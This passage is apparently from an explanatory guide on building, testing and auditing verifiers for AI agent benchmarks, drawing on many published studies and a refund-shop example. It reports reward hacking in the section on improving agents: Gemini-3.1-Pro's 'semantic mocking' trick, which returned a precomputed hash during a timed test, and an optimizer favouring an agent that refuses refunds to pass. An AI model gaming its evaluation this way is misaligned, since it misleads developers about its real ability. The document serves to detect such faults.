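| Terminus 2 | 0.185 | 0.518 | −0.043 | 0.165 |
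| Gemini CLI | 0.164 | 0.396 | 0.022 | 0.084 |

The results varied enormously between harnesses, even with the same model. Some low scores were due more to missing verifiers than to bad ones. On Terminal-Bench, the verdicts from Pi's verifiers agreed best with the official ones, but 67 of the 189 attempts received no verdict.

Veritas scored highest on all four benchmarks, but its lead is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers ran most configurations only once, and when they repeated plain Claude Code on τ²-bench, its two scores differed by 0.083, more than Veritas's 0.061 lead over it there. They had also used tasks from τ²-bench and SWE-bench to design Veritas. The two terminal benchmarks are a fairer test because the researchers added them after finalizing the design, and Veritas led by at least 0.074 on both.

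The additions didn't help everywhere. In Claude Code, they raised the Terminal-Bench score from 0.238 to 0.586 but lowered the τ²-bench score from 0.726 to 0.688. With GPT-5.6-sol as the model, plain Codex beat Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare the two.

They also removed one addition at a time and measured agreement on τ²-bench:

| Version | Agreement |
|---|---|
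| All three additions | 0.787 |
| Without the list of evidence | 0.726 |
| Without the library of rules | 0.472 |
| Without the principles | 0.250 |
| Plain OpenCode | 0.563 |

An assistant with the evidence and the rules but no principles did much worse than one with nothing extra. It wrote more checks, which rejected more correct attempts. A developer could cause the same problem by giving an assistant the shop's entire staff manual and telling it to check everything. The version with the principles but not the library also scored below plain OpenCode.

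Even with all three additions, excessive strictness remained the main problem. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Official verifiers tend to be too lenient, as the next section describes.

Reducing false rejections can also make a verifier too weak. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to identify certain positions in six protein sequences. Two vendors' coding assistants guessed the answer, and their verifiers rejected the correct one. Veritas's verifiers accepted it because they checked little beyond the format and whether each position held the right amino acid. They also rejected every wrong attempt in the test, but those attempts all had missing or damaged answer files. A well-formed answer that listed the wrong positions could have passed if those positions held the right amino acid.

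The shop doesn't face this trade-off in most of its cases. Its developer knows the headphones refund should be $64, so the assistant doesn't need to guess.

### Drafts that experts correct

In these studies, no one corrected the verifiers before the test. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that combines an assistant's drafts with expert review. Its benchmark contains 100 office tasks, such as reformatting a paper or calculating payroll, which take a person 2.3 hours on average. The verifiers check more than 2,200 items.

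For each task, the procedure works as follows:

1. A language model drafts a rubric from the task, the input files and the expected result.
2. Experts remove vague items, add missing requirements and adjust the points.
3. A coding assistant turns the rubric into a program.
4. The assistant compares the program with the rubric and lists possible mismatches.
5. Experts check the logic for each item, and the assistant writes the program again.
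6. Experts score files that agents have produced, and compare their scores with the program's, item by item.

The last step works because a disagreement can have several causes, each with its own remedy. If the code is wrong, someone corrects it. If the rubric is ambiguous, the experts rewrite it. If the experts themselves disagree, they settle on a common standard. If the agent found another valid way to do the task, the program has to accept it. Comparing only the total scores would hide errors that cancel out.

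Zhou and colleagues repeated the process until the program's scores were close enough to the experts'. They didn't measure how much each step contributed, and some verifiers may still be too strict. At least two people completed every task, and experts had to approve their files, yet on 29% of the tasks even the best human file scored zero. The experts may have missed real faults, because their approval was a quicker check than the full rubric, but a reviewer looking for overly strict verifiers should start with those tasks.

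### What the shop can delegate

The safest code to delegate is the code that resets the database, starts trials, reads transcripts and collects results. Assistants make mistakes here too, but many of these mistakes cause a crash or an obviously useless score, and the AWS study suggests that a small fix is often enough. The assistant should have the current documentation for any library it uses.

An assistant can also draft constraints and test cases from the policy. It helps to ask for a list of ambiguities at the same time, such as whether day 30 counts and whether postage counts towards the $100 limit. The shop's manager should answer those questions. None of these studies shows that an assistant can work out what the shop meant when the policy is unclear.

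The evidence supports delegating the first draft of a verifier, especially for checks on tool calls, such as whether an identity match came before the refund. It doesn't support using the draft without review. For the headphones case, the developer could give the assistant these instructions:

```
You can see: the orders, refunds and tickets tables before and after
the trial, every tool call with its result, and every message.
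Use the tables to decide whether a refund happened.
Use the result of verify_identity to decide whether a check succeeded.
The agent may use any of its tools unless a rule forbids it.
Next to every check that can fail a trial, quote the rule it enforces.
If no rule requires a check, leave it out.
```

The last two lines adapt Yin and colleagues' advice to trace every condition back to the task. The researchers haven't tested whether this reduces errors, but it makes the review easier. A reviewer who finds no rule beside the faulty list of allowed tools will know to ask which part of the task requires it.

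The shop can save more work by having the assistant write one verifier for all its cases. Each case would supply only the expected refund, the order number and whether a ticket is due. The refund cases share the same five rules, while the benchmarks' tasks have so little in common that almost every one needs a new program. The developer would then review perhaps 50 lines instead of 40 separate programs. A mistake in the shared code would affect many cases, so it would do more damage if missed but would also be easier to notice.

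## Testing the evaluator before trusting it

An evaluator can go wrong in its test cases or in its verdicts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines a kind of validity for each. A test case has task validity if an agent can pass it exactly when the agent has the ability the developer wants to measure. It has outcome validity if the verdict correctly reports whether the agent succeeded.

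The airline tasks in τ-bench lacked task validity because an agent could pass some of them by doing nothing. Some of the simulated customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty replies, and it passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

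A silent agent would also pass four of the shop's ten cases if the verifiers looked only at the database. The shop could add a rule that the agent must give a reason for every refusal and answer general questions about refunds. A silent agent would then fail all ten cases.

Zhu and colleagues turned their two criteria into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, and seven in outcome validity. The effect on scores can be large. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random tests missed too many situations.

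Several items on the checklist apply to the refund verifier. Besides preservation constraints, the checklist calls for state checks that accept every state a successful agent could leave behind. A text search should account for negation and for agents that list every possible answer. A plain search for "$64" would accept "Sorry, I couldn't refund the $64" and "You'll get $38, $64 or $102", although neither message tells the customer the refund amount.

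### Attempts with known verdicts

The developer can test a verifier before any agent exists. A short script calls the shop's tools in a fresh copy of the database and supplies fixed messages in place of the agent's. The result looks like a trial, but the developer already knows the right verdict. Suppose the headphones verifier makes four checks:

```python
def verify(before, after, calls, messages):
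    return (one_refund(before, after, order=1001, amount=64.00)
            and other_orders_unchanged(before, after)
            and match_before_refund(calls)
            and states_refund_amount(after, messages))
```

The developer could start with these ten attempts:

| Scripted attempt | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass |
| An empty run, with no tool calls and no messages | Fail |
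| Looks up the kettle before the headphones, then refunds correctly | Pass |
| Refunds correctly and writes "64 dollars" | Pass |
| Gets no match because of a typo, then a match, then refunds correctly | Pass |
| Refunds $46 and tells the customer "$46" | Fail |
| Refunds $64 without an identity check | Fail |
| Refunds $64 but never mentions the amount | Fail |
| Refunds both the headphones and the kettle | Fail |
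| Writes "Your refund of $64 is done" without paying | Fail |

Veritas (Zhang et al.) derives many of its test attempts mechanically from a reference solution. Removing a step or changing one argument to a neighbouring value produces a near miss, which the verifier should reject. Adding a harmless lookup produces a valid alternative, which it should accept.

However, an altered solution isn't always wrong. If a script removes `get_order` from the shop's reference solution, the trial is still correct, because the policy doesn't require a lookup. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues made 133 cut or damaged versions of the reference results. The official tests accepted 44 of them, but a manual review found that 34 of those 44 still met every requirement. So a person has to confirm that each near miss breaks a rule.

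It also helps to include a correct attempt that only just meets the requirements. Anthropic reported that some of METR's tasks asked agents to reach a score that the grader required them to exceed. An attempt that exactly met the target would have exposed this mismatch by failing, even if a reference solution that comfortably beat the target had passed. For the shop, the equivalent attempts are a refund on day 30 and a refund of exactly $100.00.

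### The six Verifier4Verifier checks

Yin and colleagues used official verifiers to grade verifiers written by coding assistants, but first they had to test whether the official verifiers were correct. Their procedure, Verifier4Verifier, has six checks.

| Check | What the developer does | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the verifier on every attempt and compares its verdict with the expected one | Runs the ten attempts above |
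| Repeatability | Runs it again on the same attempt from the same starting state | Repeats the run on another day, in case the verifier reads the computer's clock |
| Provenance | Links each verdict to the exact attempt and verifier version that produced it | Stores both version numbers with the result |
| Input-label consistency | Looks for attempts that need opposite verdicts but give the verifier identical information | Finds that a verifier without the transcript can't tell whether the agent checked the customer's identity |
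| Trivial baselines | Tries a verifier that always passes, one that always fails and one that accepts only the reference solution | Confirms that some attempt exposes each of them |
| Mutation testing | Puts one fault into the verifier and sees whether any attempt gets a different verdict | Deletes the identity check |

The trivial baselines and mutation testing mainly test the attempts. If the shop's only correct attempt were the reference solution, a verifier that required its exact wording would judge every attempt correctly.

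When the evaluator's verdict differs from the expected one, either may be wrong, so the developer has to check both against the policy. Yin and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't prove either is right, since the same misreading of the policy can affect both. The shop can reduce this risk by having its manager decide the expected verdicts without seeing the code.

### Deleting one check at a time

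In mutation testing, the developer makes several copies of the verifier, puts one deliberate fault into each, and runs every attempt through each copy. The attempts detect a fault if the faulty copy gives at least one of them a different verdict than the original does. Rehan's TDAD applies the same idea to an agent's prompt.

Deleting each of the four checks in turn gives these results:

| Deleted check | Attempt that now passes |
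|---|---|
| `one_refund` | Refunds $46 and tells the customer "$46" |
| `match_before_refund` | Refunds $64 without an identity check |
| `states_refund_amount` | Refunds $64 but never mentions the amount |
| `other_orders_unchanged` | None |

None of the attempts reveals that `other_orders_unchanged` is missing. The attempt that refunds the kettle still fails, because `one_refund` finds two new refunds. The developer can't tell yet whether the deleted check ever worked.

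Yin and colleagues had the same problem and removed the interfering check from both versions. Here, the developer would compare a verifier without `one_refund` to a verifier without `one_refund` or `other_orders_unchanged`. If the kettle attempt fails the first verifier and passes the second, `other_orders_unchanged` works as intended.

It is even better to add an attempt that breaks only this rule, such as one that refunds the headphones correctly but also opens a ticket about the kettle. Because the attempt makes only one refund, no other check can reject it. It also tests whether the check covers the tickets table, which a developer thinking about refunds could easily forget.

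Yin and colleagues tested 1,410 pairs of a task and a fault in its verifier, and their attempts detected the fault in every pair. They didn't count a crash as a detection, because a faulty verifier that crashes gives no verdict to compare.

The developer can also alter a check instead of deleting it, for example by changing `<= 30` to `< 30`. No attempt at the headphones case will reveal this change, because the headphones arrived 12 days ago. If all the cases use the same verifier, the day 30 case will reveal it.

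Mutation testing can't reveal a missing check, because there is nothing to delete, but a near miss can if the developer writes it from the policy. A developer who instead writes one near miss for each check in the verifier's code will omit the same rules that the code does.

### Faults in published benchmarks

Verifier4Verifier removed 45 of the 267 tasks that Yin and colleagues had collected, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another, a browser's failure to start counted as evidence that a web page was safe. One verifier gave opposite verdicts on the same attempt.

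Five of the remaining eight tasks had answer keys that conflicted with the rules for leaving out default values. The other three came from SWE-bench, where a program misread the test output and gave full credit to a report that contained no tests.

Most of these faults cause missing evidence to be counted as success, and the refund verifier could have the same problem. If the database query fails and returns an empty list both before and after the trial, `other_orders_unchanged` will find no differences and return true. The verifier should instead stop with an error, and the developer should rerun the trial.

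Zhang and colleagues audited six benchmarks and counted a fault only if they had run an attempt that demonstrated it.

| Benchmark | How it grades | Tasks tested | Tasks with confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | A separate program for each task | 82 | 27 accept wrong work or reject correct work |
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | Mainly the final database and expected tool calls | 146 | 57 accept a near miss or can't detect an empty run from the database |
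| DeepSWE | Hand-written tests for coding tasks | 106 | 36 give full marks to a reference solution with a piece missing |
| MCP-Atlas | One LLM grader for all tasks | 500 | 72 get a different verdict when the same input is graded twice |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tests on the final files | 33 | 6 accept a faulty result |
| TB-Science | Tests on the final files | 39 | 3 accept a faulty result |

One verifier in Agents' Last Exam compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks even when every transaction went to "unknown customer". The shop would make a similar mistake if it checked only that the agent had paid out $64 in total, without checking the order.

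The τ²-bench figure covers two faults. On 33 tasks, the verifier rejected an empty run but caught only 53% of the near misses on average. On 24 airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, and on 23 of these an empty run received full marks. Zhu and colleagues found the same fault in the original τ-bench a year earlier.

DeepSWE's verifiers were the strongest that Zhang and colleagues examined, yet a third of them (36) accepted an incomplete solution. The researchers made solutions incomplete by removing blocks of changed code. Removing single lines instead would have raised the count to 50, but in at least 18 tasks the line was only a comment or documentation, so they left the single-line results out. Removing some of the blocks may also have been harmless, though this is less likely.

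MCP-Atlas shows what to test in an LLM grader such as the shop's courtesy grader. The MCP-Atlas grader changed its verdict on 72 tasks and rejected a correct paraphrase on 47. Its instructions allowed numbers to be up to 5% off, but on 100 tasks it failed values that were 4% off, and on 40 it passed values that were 6% off. The shop can run its own grader twice on the same transcripts and add a few reworded replies that should get the same verdict as the originals.

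In Agents' Last Exam, 91 of the 158 suspected faults that survived a first review made a verifier too lenient, and 29 made one too strict. Verifiers written by coding assistants tend to be too strict instead, so the shop needs to test its verifier on both correct and incorrect attempts, whoever wrote it.

### When a failed trial was a success

A different kind of audit starts from trials that real agents have failed. In July 2026, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* examined 150 such trials from five benchmarks. Two language models reviewed every trial, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every trial on which the models disagreed.

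The audit found that 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%) were wrong verdicts. The agent had completed the task in 16 of them, and the task was impossible in the other seven. One impossible task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. With so few trials, the true share could plausibly be between 10% and 22%.

Error rates also varied widely between benchmarks. WebArena wrongly rejected five of 23 trials, mostly because of how it matched answers, while WorkArena, which checks database records, had no confirmed errors in 24. That is encouraging for the refund agent, whose results are also database records. But the audit included no passed trials, so it can't show how often these benchmarks accept bad work. The shop should therefore read some of its agent's passed trials as well as the failed ones.

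SWE-bench has a longer history of such audits. In 2024, 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and discarded 68.3%, often because the tests could reject valid solutions. OpenAI published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified, but researchers later found that the tests for 26 of them accepted wrong solutions.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had reviewed the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, and found that at least 59.4% of the reviewed tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

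The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. Coding assistants investigated these, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249.

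Most of the faults fell into four categories, each of which could occur in the refund shop:

| Fault | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The verifier requires the exact words "Your refund of $64" |
| Underspecified instructions | The verifier requires every ticket to name the product, but no rule mentions this |
| Tests that cover too little | The verifier checks the amount but not the order |
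| Misleading instructions | The prompt gives customers 14 days, but the verifier allows 30 |

The engineers noticed weak tests much more often than the assistants did, choosing them as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the assistants' review. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the benchmark may contain more faults.

A broken task doesn't always lower a score. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed some of those. Deleting only the tasks that agents fail would leave the overly lenient ones in place.

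### Coding assistants as auditors

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a method that gives a language model each task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment setup, and asks it to find contradictions. The team first tried it on ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to review. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 faults.

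One task required the agent to use a particular data file, but the reference solution read a different one. Another required chemical structures in a standard text notation, but the grading script checked for drug names. An expert who reads only the instruction or only the script can easily miss this kind of mismatch, because each looks reasonable alone.

Counting confirmed faults doesn't show how many the auditor missed. To measure this, Tu and colleagues used 50 biology tasks from BIXBench in which experts had independently corrected 24 faults. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to test their own auditor, which runs in Claude Code and can open files and use shell tools. They also compared its findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had set out to fix.

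| Auditor | Known faults | Share found | Share of findings that matched a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 in BIXBench | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| BenchGuard, five models together | 24 in BIXBench | 83.3% | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 in BIXBench | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 in Terminal-Bench 2 | 66.7% | 58.3% |

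The percentages count only exact matches. A single model missed a third or more of the known faults, and different models missed different ones. Auditing 50 tasks with five models cost less than $15, so the shop could afford to use several.

The last column understates precision, because the experts and maintainers also missed some problems. In one BIXBench task, the reference solution left out two samples, which the instruction didn't mention. All five models flagged the omission, which the experts had missed. When Wang and colleagues had people check 56 of their auditor's major findings, 73% were right, or 91% counting partly correct ones.

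Wang and colleagues ran their auditor on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major faults in 25.7% of them. In benchmarks of agents and tool use, the figure was 20.6%. The auditor raised some false alarms and missed some real faults, so the true share could be higher or lower.

Auditors find more faults when they can see what the agents did. On ScienceAgentBench, giving Claude Opus 4.6 the agents' programs raised the share of confirmed faults it found from 83.3% to 91.7%. The shop can audit its evaluator before the first trials and again when it has transcripts.

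### From a suspicion to a confirmed fault

An assistant that reads a verifier will usually report far more problems than exist. For Agents' Last Exam, Zhang and colleagues' auditor reported 723 suspected faults. A second model then tried to refute each one and rejected all but 158. Most of the rejected reports described intended behaviour or exaggerated a problem's severity, and very few came from misreading the code.

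The researchers then turned 70 of the suspicions into attempts and ran them. This confirmed 36 and refuted two, and one attempt failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' setup, which is a good reason to get the reference solution working before looking for subtler faults.

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, applied an even stricter procedure to AtCoder, a programming contest site. The assistants saw only a problem and one correct solution, not the official tests or the programs under audit, and wrote tests designed to make faulty programs fail. The researchers then ran the new tests on 20,375 programs that the official tests had accepted.

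Codex's tests produced 729 repeatable disagreements with the official verdicts. To decide which was right, Xie and colleagues compared each program's output with the answer that eight accepted solutions agreed on, and used a separate program to check that the test input obeyed the problem's rules. They withdrew 125 findings, all but two from a single problem, after a larger group of accepted solutions agreed with the flagged program. Another 15 were rounding differences, which left 589 faulty programs, or 2.9% of those tested.

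Together, the tests from five assistants exposed 906 faulty programs. People reviewed 203 of these findings and overturned none, so the confirmation procedure worked well. But among programs that AtCoder had rejected, Codex's tests missed 1,136 faulty ones that the official tests caught. An assistant's tests are therefore worth adding to existing tests, but they are a poor replacement.

The shop can't copy the whole procedure, because it doesn't have eight independent refund agents whose answers it can compare. It does have a policy and a manager who can interpret it. The developer could give an assistant the policy, the test cases, the reference solutions and the verifier, with these instructions:

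```
Look for attempts that follow the policy but fail the verifier,
and attempts that break the policy but pass it.
Write each one as a script that calls the shop's tools.
Run it and report the verdict.
Quote the rule that makes the verdict wrong.
If the policy doesn't settle the question, say so.
```

A script lets the developer confirm a finding in seconds, and the quoted rule lets the manager judge it without reading code. Different models find different faults, so it makes sense to use one that didn't write the verifier. The developer can add confirmed findings to the original ten attempts.

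### Once real trials exist

Scripted attempts cover only the behavior that the developer or an assistant thought of, and real agents will do other things. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation in detail and read some of the transcripts. A failure should seem fair, meaning that someone reading the transcript can see what the agent did wrong.

A developer with little time can start with the odd results. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for easy tasks that agents keep failing, which may be impossible, and for agents that succeed only on hard tasks, which may have a shortcut. If both of the shop's variants fail the plain refund but pass the same-price case, it is worth checking the verifier for the plain refund before either prompt.

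The agent must also be unable to read or alter its grader, so the shop should keep the verifier and the expected results where the agent can't access them.

The developer should rerun all the scripted attempts whenever the verifier changes. Suppose a transcript shows that the verifier rejected "64 dollars", and the developer fixes this by accepting any message that contains "64". The attempt with "64 dollars" now passes, but so would one that says "Your order number is 6401" and never mentions the refund. If the developer adds that message to the attempts as one that should fail, later reruns will catch this kind of mistake before the verifier is used in a comparison.

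## Improving an agent against a fixed evaluator

So far, a person has written each variant of the refund agent, and the evaluator has compared them. A program can also write the variants. It runs the agent on the test cases, gives the transcripts and verdicts to a language model, asks for an edit, keeps the edit if the score rises, and repeats. Rehan's TDAD does this with prompts and tool descriptions. Other systems also let the model rewrite the tools and control logic, an approach researchers call harness evolution.

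Such a search makes the evaluator's errors more harmful. Suppose the verifier for the $100.01 case checks that the agent paid no refund but not that it opened a ticket. A developer comparing two handwritten variants may never notice the gap, because both usually open one. A program that tries 200 edits will probably find one that makes the agent refuse large refunds. Refusing takes fewer steps than escalating, so the agent passes the case more often, and the program keeps the edit.

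In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents write down lessons from one finished task and use them on another. One of Gemini-3.1-Pro's lessons was a trick it called "semantic mocking". On a task that rewarded faster computation of SHA-256, a function that turns data into a short fingerprint, the agent's program computed the fingerprint during the warm-up and returned the stored answer during the timed test. The agent's best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the computation was no faster.

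Even with a perfect verifier, the program can keep edits that scored well by luck or that help only on the particular cases used for testing. For example, if it tries 20 equally good variants, the one that scores highest does so by chance.

### VeriEvolve, step by step

*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, October 2026) tested a search in which a language model also writes the verifier. The main experiment used the 30 file tasks in MCPMark, a benchmark in which agents change files, databases and websites. Experts needed several hours to create each MCPMark task and its handwritten verifier. The researchers hid these verifiers from the models and used them to check the results.

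One task, `structure_mirror`, asks the agent to copy a tree of folders without the files inside. The agent must put a placeholder file in every empty folder, leave out folders that hold more than two files, and add a suffix to any folder name that contains a digit. VeriEvolve handles each task in three stages:

1. **Build the verifier.** A model reads the instruction and the starting files, then describes several possible end states, some correct and some wrong. A program creates each one in a separate copy of the files. These "challenge states" do the same job as the scripted attempts in the previous section. The model then writes a verifier and corrects it until it accepts at least 90% of the correct states and rejects at least 80% of the near misses.
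2. **Freeze it and search.** The agent's workflow has five parts: understanding the task, planning, acting, inspecting the result and post-processing. Each part has a small pool of alternative instructions. In each round, the system tries up to five combinations. The frozen verifier gives each result a partial score and a list of failed checks, which a model uses to write new alternatives. The search stops when the verifier accepts a result or after 15 rounds.
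3. **Revise the verifier.** If the verifier has accepted a wrong result from a weak model, a program compares it with a correct result from a strong model. The differences become new challenge states, the model corrects the verifier, and the search starts again.

The weak model was GLM-5.2 and the strong one was Claude. The benchmark's own verifiers gave these results:

| | GLM-5.2 | Claude |
|---|---|---|
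| Tasks solved before the search | 6 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Tasks solved after the search | 18 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Final results that VeriEvolve's verifiers accepted | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

GLM-5.2 gained 12 tasks and lost none, which chance can hardly explain. Claude's three extra tasks could be chance (p = 0.25).

VeriEvolve's verifiers agreed with the benchmark's on all 141 challenge states, 62 of which were near misses. As with TDAD's hidden tests, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude wrote both the states and the verifiers. The 122 distinct results that agents produced later were a better test, and the two sets of verifiers agreed on 113 of them. VeriEvolve's verifiers rejected six correct results and accepted three incorrect ones, for a TPR of 87% and a TNR of 96%.

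A search can greatly increase a low false acceptance rate. Among the distinct results kept from GLM-5.2's runs, the verifiers wrongly accepted 3 of 66 incorrect ones, or about 5%. Among the results on which the runs ended, they wrongly accepted 3 of 12, or 25%. A run ends as soon as the verifier accepts a result, so every false acceptance becomes a final result. In two of the three tasks, this happened in the first round, before GLM-5.2 could improve its result.

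The third was `structure_mirror`. Eight empty folders each needed a placeholder, but the verifier checked only five of them. The challenge state for this rule had no placeholders, so it couldn't reveal that three folders went unchecked. GLM-5.2 then produced a copy without placeholders in those three folders, and the verifier accepted it.

To repair the verifier, VeriEvolve compared GLM-5.2's copy with Claude's and ignored any difference that the instruction didn't support. It then built pairs of challenge states that differed only in the missing items. The revised verifier had to reject GLM-5.2's copy, accept Claude's, judge the new pairs correctly and leave every earlier verdict unchanged. A three-line change met these requirements, and GLM-5.2 solved the task in the next search.

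The same procedure removed the other two false acceptances. One verifier had ignored line breaks at the end of a file, and another hadn't checked that the corrected code was present. GLM-5.2 still failed both tasks, but the verifiers now rejected its results.

After GLM-5.2 had solved `structure_mirror`, file-synchronisation software added a duplicate folder to the working copy. VeriEvolve treated the folder as the agent's mistake and wrote a revision that checked for it. Li and colleagues noticed and excluded that revision from their results. The shop could similarly blame its agent for a row that a database backup added during a trial.

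The results for PostgreSQL, a database system, were weaker. VeriEvolve built verifiers for 18 of 21 tasks, and the other three depended on things the verifier couldn't observe. The 18 verifiers agreed with the benchmark's on 115 of 120 challenge states. Fifteen were good enough for the search, but Claude and GLM-5.2 solved the same three of those 15 tasks and no others. Claude solved them in the first round, while GLM-5.2 needed 11, 2 and 7 further rounds. Eight of GLM-5.2's 12 unsuccessful runs ended because a round took more than an hour. A sound verifier can't help much if the agent can't do the task or runs out of time.

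### What a new project would lack

The researchers relied on the benchmark's verifiers in three ways, although no model saw them. They used a new verifier in the search only if it agreed with the benchmark's on at least 85% of its challenge states. They also used the benchmark's verdicts to find the three false acceptances and to confirm that each of Claude's reference results was correct. The shop has no such verifier, which is why it needs to build one.

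Li and colleagues looked back at their data for a substitute. If the system had flagged every accepted result from GLM-5.2 that differed from Claude's accepted result, it would have flagged 13 of 21: all three false acceptances and ten correct results. That is too imprecise to trigger automatic revisions, but a person could use the flags to decide which results to read. The shop could do the same with two models and have its manager judge the differences.

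This method fails when both models make the same mistake. The stronger model can also be the one that is wrong. In a small test on Notion, a note-taking application, a verifier accepted a result from Claude that the benchmark's verifier rejected. So the shop still needs scripted attempts with known verdicts and some transcripts that staff have labelled.

It is also unclear how much of GLM-5.2's gain came from better instructions. The model had five attempts per task for its starting score, but up to 75 in the full search. The researchers didn't test the original instructions with 75 attempts. They also ran a separate search for each task, so the results can't show whether one improved agent would handle new tasks, as the shop's agent must.

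### Whether the gains carry over to new cases

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (July 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 to examine both questions. They tested an existing method, AHE, which reads the transcripts of past runs and rewrites the agent harness. When AHE searched for improvements on the same tasks used for scoring, the average pass rate of three models rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. Running the original agent five times on each task and using the tests to pick a successful attempt gave 82.0%. When a search makes many attempts, its gain may therefore come from the attempts alone.

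They then split the tasks, using 45 for AHE's search, 10 to choose the best version and 34 to measure it. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With two runs of 34 tasks, a single trial is worth about 1.5 points, so none of these changes means much. The sample is also too small to rule out a real gain of several points.

Three other studies report gains on tasks that the search didn't use:

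| Study | Cases used in the search | Held-out cases | Change in pass rate on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 45, plus 10 for selection | 34 | +1.2, 0 and −1.4 points |
| HarnessCompass | 50 | 450 | +8.8 points |
| DarwinX, terminal tasks | 94 | 41 | +7.3 points for each of two models |
| DarwinX, web tasks | 300 machine-written | 1,260 | +49.5 points |
| Xu, five benchmarks | 60 from each | 29 to 100 from each | +5.3, +5.0, +1.9 and −9.2 points |

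*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system, HarnessCompass, raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on the 450 held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks from 51.6% to 60.4%. AHE reached 54.7% from the same starting point. The new agent harness also improved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had played no part in the search, but by only 3.4 points.

HarnessCompass bans any edit that names a particular task, test, file or function. The model that writes the edits must ask whether each one would help with a software library it has never seen, and drop it otherwise. The researchers started with this ban and then added two more features:

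| Version | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| With the ban | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Also with the agent's own reports of what hindered it | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Also with code and instructions edited separately, then merged | 66.0% | 60.4% |

Adding the agent's reports raised the search score by 4 points, or two tasks, but lowered the held-out score by 2.6 points, or about 12 tasks. A developer who saw only the search score would have kept the worse agent.

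*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai et al., 2026) keeps a population of agent variants and merges those that solve different tasks. A new variant must solve something its parent could not, without losing much of what its parent could do, and must succeed again on repeated runs before it can influence the search. On the terminal tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 went from solving 25 of 41 to solving 28, and GPT-5.5 from 20 to 23. The gain for Opus could easily be chance (p = 0.45). The score on the tasks used in the search rose from 50.5% to 100%, far above the final 68.3% on new tasks.

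The web experiment is much stronger evidence. A model wrote 300 practice requests for ten web applications, and an LLM grader scored the attempts. Programs graded the final test, which used 1,260 other tasks for the same applications. GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, even with every success that broke the researchers' rules counted as a failure. However, the starting agent was originally a coding agent, and GPT-5.5 with an existing browser harness scores 86.1%. Most of the gain therefore only brought the agent level with a tool the developers could have used from the start.

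In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had each model rewrite its own agent harness, starting from 49 lines of code. GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gained about 5 points. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2. Much of the improvement came from fixing basic faults. For example, the original code didn't limit the length of a tool's output, so one long result could end the run.

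GPT-5.6 Luna's loss came from code it added to a customer-service agent. The code deleted old parts of long conversations, including the customer's requests, and the agent then kept searching for the deleted information. Luna treated these searches as pointless repetition and cut the history even further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Xu's system accepted any edit that ran without crashing, including these.

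The studies differ in several ways that could explain their different results. The starting agents in the positive studies often had more obvious room for improvement. HarnessCompass ran its models without extended reasoning, while Wang and colleagues used a high reasoning setting and thought the remaining failures on Terminal-Bench might be due to the models. A team that already has a sensible prompt and reliable tools should expect gains closer to those Wang and colleagues found than to the 49.5-point gain on web tasks.

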